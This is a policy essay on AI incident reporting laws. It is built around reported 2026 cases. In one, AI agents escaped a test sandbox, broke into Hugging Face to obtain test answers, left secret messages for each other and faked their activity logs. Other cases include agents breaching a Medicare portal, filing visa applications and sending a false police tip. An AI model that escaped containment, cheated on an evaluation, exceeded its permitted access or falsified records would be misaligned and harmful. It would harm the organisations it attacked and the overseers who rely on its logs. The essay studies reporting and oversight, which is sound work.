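On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible were its own and ran on two of its models, at least one of them unreleased.

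According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block them and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 agents joined the attack, and a later investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. The attack caused no physical injury and only limited financial loss.

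### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not intended to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Arnold and Llerena went through the definition in detail, but Snow and the spokesperson did not.

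The first three categories are easy to rule out. Even if the agents' escape was a loss of control, it didn't kill or injure anyone, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI therefore had to report the incident only if it met every condition of the fourth category.

The first requirement was that the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. The agents had certainly got around its restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide this. The agents may just have used every available means to solve the task. The faked logs that METR later found make deception seem much more likely. But the deception had to be aimed at OpenAI, and an AI agent's purpose is hard to establish.

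The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception is narrower than Mission Local suggests when it describes SB 53 as limited to incidents outside an evaluation, and it resembles the nuclear rule on planned tests. OpenAI designed its test to draw out hacking skills in a controlled environment but, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, not to make the agents deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. The incident therefore arguably meets this requirement.

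The last requirement, that the behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. The attack arguably meets it, because SB 53 names unsupervised cyberattacks as one route to catastrophe, but breaking into one company falls far short of killing 50 people. Arnold and Llerena add that almost any improvement in a model's capabilities increases the potential harm, so it is unclear how much more an incident has to demonstrate.

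The officials' conclusion is therefore defensible, but it reveals a problem with the trigger. A developer may need a long investigation to find out whether its model was deceptive or has become more dangerous. An incident report is meant to start that investigation, so the law requires the findings too early.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, but only if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener may be right, but OpenAI could have made much the same argument about risk under SB 1047.

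### Why the EU's answer was uncertain

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Whether it had to is less clear, for two separate reasons.

One unclear term in the Act is "property". The attack caused no death or injury and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and Fischer and Presta see no infringement of fundamental rights, so serious harm to property is the most plausible basis for a report. The agents broke into computer systems and took information, but the Act does not specify whether this harms "property" or how much harm would be serious. If the Commission's guidelines are right that a serious cybersecurity breach is enough, the attack clearly qualifies, but a court could decide that the guidelines add something the Act does not contain.

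Lawyers disagree about whether the definition covers the attack. Fischer and Presta think it arguably does not. Herbosch and Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The other difficulty is that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI was testing its agents internally, so it could argue that the Act did not apply. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not plan such a test, but its agents acted on a real company's systems.

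The Commission told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that internal use of a model "might constitute market placement" and that it would assess each incident separately. A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, gives some support to the opposite view. It suggests that developers' duties should not cover a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

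Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case did not give companies enough legal certainty. He said the EU would need to update the law if the exemption covered escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risks, argued that the Act already applies once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment and starts acting in the real world. Uuk's reading fits the exemption's purpose better, because the exemption is there to let developers experiment without regulatory burdens and was probably not meant to cover attacks on outsiders. The question will remain open until the Commission or a court decides it.

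California's SB 53 has no comparable gap. It requires a developer to state in its report whether the incident involved internal use of a model. So OpenAI might have been excused from reporting in Europe because of the test setting, even though the harm was arguably covered. In California, the setting was mostly not an obstacle, but the harm was too small to require a report.

The first official answer may come soon, because the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

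OpenAI's decisions also show how much discretion the definition gives developers. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company did not report two other incidents. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, according to independent researchers, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv infers that OpenAI interprets the duty to report fairly narrowly.

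The Hugging Face attack is a much simpler case under the federal definition. That definition fits the attack best, but nobody has to follow it. The agents took significant actions that nobody had instructed and defeated the controls that confined them to the sandbox. No outside adversary directed them. Their escape would have been a control incident for OpenAI even if they had reached the internet and stopped there, and the attack was also a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

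The federal definition also covers more unusual events. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Hoefer considers this very similar to a control incident. It seems to have involved no serious harm or deception, so it would probably not be reportable in California or the EU.

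### Rules in other countries

Few other governments would have required reports of these events. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* compares 20 "middle powers", defined as jurisdictions that have influence over AI but host no frontier developer. They include the EU but not the United States or China. Eight have no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI, and France and Germany have only the duties in EU law. Outside the EU, no binding duty to report is in force for developers of such models. None of the 20 has a binding duty to report near misses.

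South Korea comes closest to a trigger based on risk. Its guidelines for the financial sector ask companies to tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could escalate into systemic risk has occurred or may occur. A company can therefore report a concern without first deciding how serious it is. But the guidelines are voluntary. A draft rule for developers of high-performance AI was out for consultation when the study appeared in August 2026.

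Elsewhere, governments often reuse reporting channels from other fields. Israel's money-laundering authority tells financial bodies to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicions, and Indian guidance lists AI-assisted exploitation among the events that require a cyber-incident report. This approach is quick to set up because the regulator already knows the companies. But the triggers were designed for other purposes, so an AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not require a report, however serious it is.

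Brazil has a binding rule that applies only to its courts, which must report adverse events involving generative AI to another judicial body. Brazil's general AI bill, which includes duties for developers, has been before the legislature for more than three years.

China also relies mainly on broader rules. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies that offer such services to the public to report illegal content to the authorities when they discover it. This requirement applies to what a model produces and would not cover most actions by an agent. Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report events above certain levels of severity, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data or direct losses of more than 5 million yuan. Under such rules, the duty to report falls mainly on the organisation whose network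 was attacked, which may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

The China-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Its definition of an AI incident covers failures during both development and use, but only if they have a consequence such as injury or property loss.

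### Proposals to widen the triggers

The Hugging Face attack prompted several proposals. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. These changes would address both gaps the attack exposed, because incidents would be reportable even if they caused no serious harm or the model had not been released.

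In an article republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Arnold and Llerena propose basing reporting requirements on what a government needs to learn. The requirements would cover events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety or security. The theft of a model would count even if it hurt nobody. Deception or loss of control would each be enough to require a report, but a developer would no longer have to establish either one.

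In September Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked officials to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. They were asked to consider whether to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition of critical safety incidents, so that it would cover the recent cases. The recommendations arrived on November 18 and call for expanded incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The definition in SB 53 stays the same unless the legislature amends it. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now says publicly that SB 53 should be stronger.

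The most obvious objection to a wider trigger is that it could produce too many reports. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every such event counted as a near miss, an authority could receive far more reports than its staff could read. This is one reason Gailmard and colleagues wanted to start with narrowly defined, severe events.

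Reporting also takes developers' time, often when they are still trying to contain the problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only a short notice for events that meet a broad trigger, and a full account for those that meet a narrower one. Developers could report less urgent events periodically, and combine or anonymise some of them. That seems reasonable for a company with thousands of similar minor failures, though an authority that receives only totals may miss a failure that differs from the rest.

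A badly chosen trigger can also discourage testing. If developers must report only what they find in a risk assessment, they can avoid reporting by doing fewer or weaker assessments. Polinsky and Shavell identified the same problem in product disclosure. Arnold and Llerena propose also setting a minimum standard for the assessments.

Vague wording is harder to fix. Words such as "deception" and "loss of control" require judging what an AI agent was trying to do or how much control its developer had. A company that prefers not to report can usually interpret them in a way that avoids reporting, and an honest one may not know what the law requires. Replacing these words with "unexpected" would not help much, because the developer would have to decide what it had expected. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to refine the definition over time, much as the Board of Trade could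 add new kinds of reportable railway accident by order.

A regulator with that power could list observable events, as aviation and nuclear regulators do. For example, it could require a report whenever an agent gains access to a computer system outside the environment its operator set for it. The Hugging Face attack and the visa applications would both have qualified, and nobody would have had to decide whether the agents were deceptive or the harm was serious. Such a rule would also cover many trivial cases, and developers would find new kinds of failure that were not on the list. The rule would work only if developers noticed what their agents had done. Anthropic's model filed its visa applications in May and August, and the company disclosed them in October.

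## How failures are noticed, timed and recorded

Anthropic's model filed its first visa application in May 2026, but the company did not find out until late September. It could not have reported the failure before then, whatever the deadline. AI laws generally start the reporting deadline when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that barely monitors its agents can go months without reporting an incident and still not miss a deadline.

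Someone also has to work out whose system caused the failure. A website owner who finds strange activity may not be able to tell that it came from an AI agent, let alone who was running it.

### When each party found out

Four dates matter in any incident: when it happened, when the developer detected it, when the developer told an authority, and when the developer told the people or organisations affected. Critics who call a report late may mean the gap between any two of these dates, and a legal deadline shortens only some of these gaps.

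*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model submitted one visa application in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic discovered the applications only shortly before it told the State Department about them on October 8.

Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. On a page about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The police didn't notice the tip because it went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. They later called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable", but 72 of the 81 days had passed before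 Anthropic detected the tip, so a stricter reporting deadline could have shortened the delay by at most nine days.

OpenAI took at least 29 days to report an incident in Australia after detecting it. An agent it had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, but waited until September 10 to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

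| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to the organisation affected | Event to detection | Detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 | About four months for the first | About one to two weeks |
| Philadelphia tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | 72 days | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |

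Even then, the Australian government was slow to react. OpenAI had emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Services Australia has a security centre that works around the clock, but its staff checked this inbox only once a day and didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. After a weekend, they confirmed on September 15 that the portal had a security flaw. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

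Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said the agent had accessed only aggregated statistics and the impact was relatively minor, but called the delay in reporting utterly unacceptable. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but a law that named one office to receive such reports and required it to watch for them would probably have saved several days.

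In all three cases the affected organisation was part of a government, so telling the victim was almost the same as telling the state. When an agent breaks into a private company, these are separate tasks. A regulator may be able to wait a few days, but the company needs to know sooner so it can close the security hole the agent used.

### Searching old records

Anthropic and OpenAI found these incidents by searching records of what their models had done weeks or months earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how difficult such a search can be. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its AI model, Claude, might have reached the internet. It found three cases of Claude breaking into real organisations' systems and disclosed them on July 30.

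In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic realised that its scan had missed some tests with internet access. The missed tests included a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

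A clean result from a search like this covers only the records searched and the behaviour the searchers were looking for. Anthropic published its clean result on September 9 and discovered the visa applications and the police tip later that month. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the later cases as significantly less severe than the break-ins, though a police department that has received a false lead may disagree.

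Monitoring agents while they run could catch some failures much sooner. The break-ins happened because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly offline test to the internet, so any traffic to an outside website was a warning sign. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed such traffic before July 23, whether anyone had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. The office complained that Anthropic had not answered the first question when Congress asked it in August.

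NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the federal guidance on control incidents, recommends sending agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway and restricting it to approved sites where possible. It also advises developers to check that their monitors work. A gateway might have caught the visa applications, since the model was supposed to be using a practice form. It would have been less useful in Philadelphia, where the model was meant to visit ordinary websites and Anthropic's instructions had not ruled out submitting forms. To catch that tip, a monitor would have had to recognise that a permitted action was harmful on that page.

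### Working out whose agent it was

Hugging Face disclosed its breach five days before OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. In the two incidents that OpenAI did not report to the EU, on the German-language website and at the RubyGems registry, outsiders also encountered the behaviour before its source was known. OpenAI has not confirmed the researchers' account of the RubyGems incident.

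Neither side in a dispute like the one over RubyGems has all the evidence. The registry can record what reached its servers and when, and OpenAI can record what its agents did, but outsiders can't search OpenAI's records. Someone has to match the two sets of records, and at present that mostly happens when the developer agrees to look. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and voluntary disclosures by developers, victims and government evaluators.

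Attribution can also determine when a deadline starts. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the time limit starts when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a developer that sincerely doubts this has no deadline yet. Developers that would prefer not to know therefore have little reason to investigate.

GovAI recommends requiring more reliable attribution of agents. A developer could, for example, send all its agents' traffic through publicly listed addresses, or have its gateway attach a signed identifier that websites can check. The Philadelphia police could then have seen at once that the tip came from an Anthropic model. These measures would help less with an agent that escapes, because it may reach the internet by a route that bypasses the gateway or through a computer it has broken into.

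For those cases, a developer needs precisely timed records that it can search by the time and address a victim supplies. The victim also needs somewhere to send those details. The federal guidance advises developers to set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents, and SB 53 requires California's emergency office to accept reports from the public as well as from developers. The state channel is more useful when the victim doesn't know which developer to contact.

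### Deadlines and required contents

Once a developer knows about a reportable event, its deadline depends on where the law applies and, in Europe, on the kind of harm.

| Rule | Recipient | Deadline | Required contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | The article does not list any |
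| EU Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Dates, harm, chain of events, model involved and response; later, an analysis of the root cause |
| California SB 53 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use |
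| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Date, why the event qualifies and a short description |

The three incidents in the first table may not have been reportable under any of these rules, but the deadlines are still useful for comparison. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police nine days after it found the tip, which is within California's 15 days but well over New York's 72 hours. OpenAI took 29 days in Australia and would have missed every deadline in the table. None of the four rules sets a deadline for telling the victim.

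The 15 days allowed under Article 73 of the AI Act can start when a deployer, such as a hospital or bank, becomes aware of an incident, even if the developer does not yet know about it. The Act therefore requires deployers to inform the developer immediately, since a delay could use up the developer's time to report.

The White House's demand for immediate disclosure is stricter still, and its task force added that it would not tolerate delayed notification. But the statement, which Curi and colleagues reproduce in full, does not specify whether the delay is measured from the incident or from its discovery. Anthropic could claim to have been fairly prompt after discovering the incident, but not after the incident itself.

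### A short notice first, a full report later

The drawback of fast deadlines is that the engineers who know most about an incident are probably busy stopping it, and their first explanation may be wrong. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post, adds that commercial and political pressures push a developer towards a coherent story before it has the evidence for one. The developer may be badly placed to judge how much the technical facts matter, even if it is closest to them.

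Older reporting regimes ask for two reports, an early notice that something has happened and a later report that can explain it. An American nuclear plant must notify the regulator within one, four or eight hours, depending on the type of event, and then has 60 days to submit a written report. Aircraft operators must notify accident investigators immediately and file a written report within ten days of an accident.

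Article 73 of the EU's AI Act similarly lets a developer submit an incomplete report first and complete it later. Under the Code of Practice, a developer must send updates at least every four weeks after the initial report until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. California's SB 53 lets a developer amend its report but does not require a fuller one.

Anthropic's search for break-ins gives some support to the worry about haste. Its first scan missed one of the four break-ins, and the company says it used a quicker method partly to disclose incidents fast. But it corrected the record 41 days later, and the three organisations it had already identified were better off hearing in July than waiting for a complete count in September.

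In Australia, waiting for a complete account did more damage. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had meant to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It also apologised for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). While OpenAI waited, Services Australia was running a server with a flaw that it didn't know about and that someone else could have found. A few sentences from OpenAI in mid-August would have let the agency start fixing the flaw about a month earlier. The slow report delayed containment, which is what critics of fast deadlines want to protect.

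The objection is stronger when a law requires conclusions early. SB 53, for example, requires a developer's report to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A law could instead limit the first notice to what the developer already knows: what happened and when, which system was involved, whether it is still running, and whom to call.

### What an investigator needs

A "short and plain" description suits a first notice but isn't much use to an investigator. A developer could describe the Philadelphia incident accurately by writing that its model had submitted a false tip on a police website during a browsing exercise. To tell whether the model had broken a rule, an investigator would also need its instructions. ABC News reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy things, open or use accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but had said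 nothing about other forms.

An investigator would want the AI agent's instructions, a log of its actions in order, the exact model version, and a list of the tools it could use. Documentation of the surrounding system would show what permissions the agent had and which monitors should have detected the failure. A nuclear plant's written report must be similarly thorough, with a detailed narrative, the cause of each failure if known, the corrective actions planned, and any similar earlier events at the plant.

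Some of this material can't be public. Anthropic left the affected organisations' names and some other details out of its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A confidential report to an authority could include the omitted information.

An incident report can't include evidence that nobody kept. In slides for a NIST workshop, Amazon Web Services (2026) warned that its customers lack logs of prompts and responses, histories of model versions and traces of agents' decisions, and that evidence they do not collect before an incident "does not exist". The company sells tools for collecting such data, but the point is hard to dispute. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) adds that an operator with poor records may shut down much more than it needs to, because it can't tell how far a failure has spread.

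Collecting, retaining and analyzing evidence is one of the ten practices in the federal guidance. Under the guidance, according to Hoefer, developers should reconstruct what their agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. They should also use tamper-resistant logs, because logs can be faked, as they were in the Hugging Face attack. It is probably safest for a separate system to record an agent's actions somewhere the agent cannot reach.

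Evidence can also disappear when a developer repairs a system. Article 73 requires the developer to investigate a serious incident, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. It can still switch the system off.

How long to keep routine logs is a harder question. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the automatic logs of high-risk systems, once the postponed rules apply. The minimum would not cover Anthropic's internal tests, but the fourth break-in suggests that six months may be too short. The break-in happened in January and came to light in August, and Anthropic could find it only because the company still had the transcripts. The Code of Practice requires developers to keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, but this does not help if the original logs are deleted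 before anyone notices the incident.

GovAI wants the law to specify what data frontier developers must preserve. Keeping everything would be expensive, and logs of real users' conversations contain private information that could leak. Records of internal tests raise fewer privacy problems, and Anthropic and OpenAI found most of their known incidents in those tests, so a longer minimum retention period for test records would be a reasonable place to start.

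## Why failures go unreported and what changes that

A company can keep perfect logs of a failure and still not report it. Unreported failures are hard to count because an authority sees only the reports it receives. Researchers therefore look for events in a separate record, such as patients' medical files, and check how many were reported.

### How much goes missing

In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department examined how much patient harm hospital staff had reported. Doctors had already reviewed the records of a sample of patients on Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, who left hospital in October 2008, and identified the cases in which care had harmed the patient. The inspector general's staff then asked the hospitals for the matching incident reports. Every hospital had a reporting system, but hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the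 cases. They had not thought another 61% needed reporting, and the remaining 25% were of a kind they usually reported but had missed this time.

These were internal hospital reports, so the failures were lost before they could reach any outside authority. A 2025 follow-up, on patients discharged ten years later, found that hospitals still failed to capture half of the harm. The improvement may be smaller than it looks because the two studies used different samples and methods.

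Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions doctors had reported with those researchers found by searching more intensively. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

British employers must by law report certain workplace injuries, including any that keep someone from their normal work for more than seven days. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces this law, checks their reports against a household survey that asks people whether they were hurt at work. It estimates that employers report about half of the non-fatal injuries they should. The raw totals for 2023/24 show a much larger gap, with about 61,700 non-fatal injuries reported by employers and about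 604,000 implied by the survey, but most of the injuries in the survey estimate were too minor to require a report.

Reporting rates can be high even when reporting is largely voluntary. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. A bird strike is rarely anyone's fault, so people risk little by reporting one. Several people may also notice the same strike. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the regulator's database and added details to another 7%.

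There seems to be no comparable figure for AI developers, whose internal tests often have no outside witness. But an authority could copy the hospital method by drawing a random sample of a developer's test transcripts, having reviewers look for reportable events, and checking how many the developer had reported.

### When reporting pays

A simple model explains some of this underreporting. A company that considers only its own costs gains by reporting a failure when the cost of reporting is lower than the chance of discovery multiplied by the cost of being found out.

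Suppose that compensation and other consequences of a failure cost a company 9 if the failure becomes known. Preparing a report adds 1, while being caught hiding the failure adds a penalty of 4. Reporting therefore costs 10 and being found out costs 13, so the company gains by reporting only if discovery is more than 77% likely (10/13). The two costs are close because most of each comes from the failure itself.

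| Change | Cost of reporting | Cost of being found out | Reporting pays if discovery is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 13 | 77% |
| The penalty for hiding rises from 4 to 17 | 10 | 26 | 38% |
| The penalty for hiding rises from 4 to 56 | 10 | 65 | 15% |
| Legal protection cuts the cost of reporting | 2 | 13 | 15% |

In this example, a legislature would have to make the penalty 14 times as large to have the same effect as protection. Instead of changing either, it could make discovery more likely, as whistleblowers do.

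Discovering failures may be the weakest part of AI incident reporting. In a comment on *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina's CircleID article comparing AI incident reporting with aviation's, Justin Philip Flores points out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft go off course without anyone reporting it, while an AI oversight body would depend on what developers chose to disclose.

The model leaves out a lot. Most of the hospital staff who failed to report did not realise there was anything to report, so they had not weighed up the consequences. Protection from punishment would not have helped them, but a clear list of reportable events might have, and the inspector general recommended one. People within a company also have different worries. An engineer who finds a failure may fear losing their job, and a manager may worry about a product launch, even when the company as a whole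 would gain by reporting. Some companies also report without a clear legal duty, as Anthropic did when it told the State Department about its model's visa applications.

### Fines

From January 2027, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report a critical safety incident, and up to $3 million for each later violation (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). These penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. California's maximum is also $1 million per violation (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026). The robotaxi company Cruise paid a similar amount in 2024, when the US road safety regulator fined it $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports.

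A fine that is small relative to the cost of a failure encourages reporting only when discovery is almost certain. Suppose a failure would cost a company $20 million in compensation and lost business if the company reported it or someone else discovered it, but nothing if it stayed hidden. With a $1 million fine for silence, reporting pays only if discovery is more than 95% likely. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, and at that maximum, reporting would pay if discovery was more than about 6% likely. Maximum fines are rare, though, so a company would probably expect to pay much less.

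Other laws can make concealment riskier. Companies listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its products are. But Merken and Scarcella note that these laws may not cover an AI system's alarming behaviour during testing if it leaks no data and harms no investors or consumers.

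Larger fines give a company more reason not to look for failures. New York's law only partly counters this by starting the 72-hour reporting period when a developer learns facts that establish a reasonable belief that an incident happened, even if the developer has not yet concluded that one did.

A company that finds an old failure, or hesitates too long over a recent one, may be fined for reporting late. If that fine is as large as the fine for not reporting at all, the company might as well stay silent and hope the failure isn't discovered. A sensible schedule of fines would therefore set a much smaller fine for reporting late than for never reporting.

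### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what their company would rather hide. In 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, told the US road safety regulator that the company was not properly addressing engine defects. Hyundai fired him. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties over late recalls, and in 2021 the regulator awarded Kim more than $24 million of the money it had collected.

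Kim's case shows why protection alone may not be enough. A law against retaliation lets a dismissed employee sue, but the case may take years, and other employers may be wary of hiring someone who reported a former employer. A reward compensates for some of that risk but can also attract weak claims, so the American scheme pays only when the information leads to a large penalty.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a serious danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, though in a small team the company may still be able to guess who reported. The law does less for an engineer outside the safety team who notices a problem, but general whistleblower laws may still apply.

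Whistleblowers can reveal only what somebody at the company knows. Apparently nobody at Anthropic knew about the false murder tip for more than two months, so no employee could have reported it during that time. Whistleblowers are more useful when a company has found a failure and decided not to disclose it.

### NASA as a go-between

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

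The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme the next year. But pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, whose analysts read them and may call the reporter with questions. The analysts then remove names and other identifying details, so the FAA sees what went wrong without learning who reported it. They send back the slip with the reporter's name as proof of filing. NASA keeps the anonymous account in a public database and publishes lessons in a bulletin called CALLBACK.

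Accascina once used the system after clipping the edge of restricted airspace near an airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, so an instruction to "remain clear" sounded like "you are cleared". No harm resulted, but the same confusion could easily happen to someone else on a busier day.

The report also gave Accascina limited immunity. The FAA can still learn of a violation from another source, such as radar, and put it on a pilot's record. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. This promise does not apply if:

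- the violation was deliberate
- it involved a crime or an accident
- it showed that the pilot was unqualified or not competent to fly
- the FAA had found that the pilot committed another violation in the previous five years.

NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names attached. NASA's confidential aviation reporting system is therefore built for honest mistakes that did little or no harm. It has collected more than two million reports, but these can't show how often such mistakes happen, because nobody knows how many went unreported.

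AI has no obvious equivalent of NASA. The Linux Foundation has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, in which companies would share failures with one another and governments would be "non-controlling observers". Accascina's main objection is that no one in it would fill NASA's role as a public body with no commercial interest. The US government's own AI centre, which helped write the federal guidance on control incidents, is a possible candidate because it has no regulatory powers. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Developers may hesitate to report failures to the centre if they think the information will reach the officials who have threatened them.

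### Compulsory reports with protection

ASRS is voluntary, but the EU's Regulation 376/2014 combines similar protections with a legal duty to report. Pilots, controllers, engineers and others on a specified list must report certain safety events within 72 hours of learning of them, usually to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to tell the authority. They can report anything else voluntarily. If an organisation finds a safety risk, it must send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days and, in principle, the final results within three months.

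Authorities may not use the reports to assign blame, and they must keep reporters' names out of their databases. Governments may not take action over an unintentional violation they know of only through a report, although criminal law still applies. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of a report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or cases where someone plainly ignored an obvious risk and fell far short of their professional duty. Aviation specialists call this approach a "just culture".

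In 2001, Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers but promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. The country's air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The number of such incidents is unlikely to have tripled in a year, so most of the increase probably came from controllers reporting incidents they would previously have left unreported. Because Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, it is impossible to tell from these figures how much each contributed.

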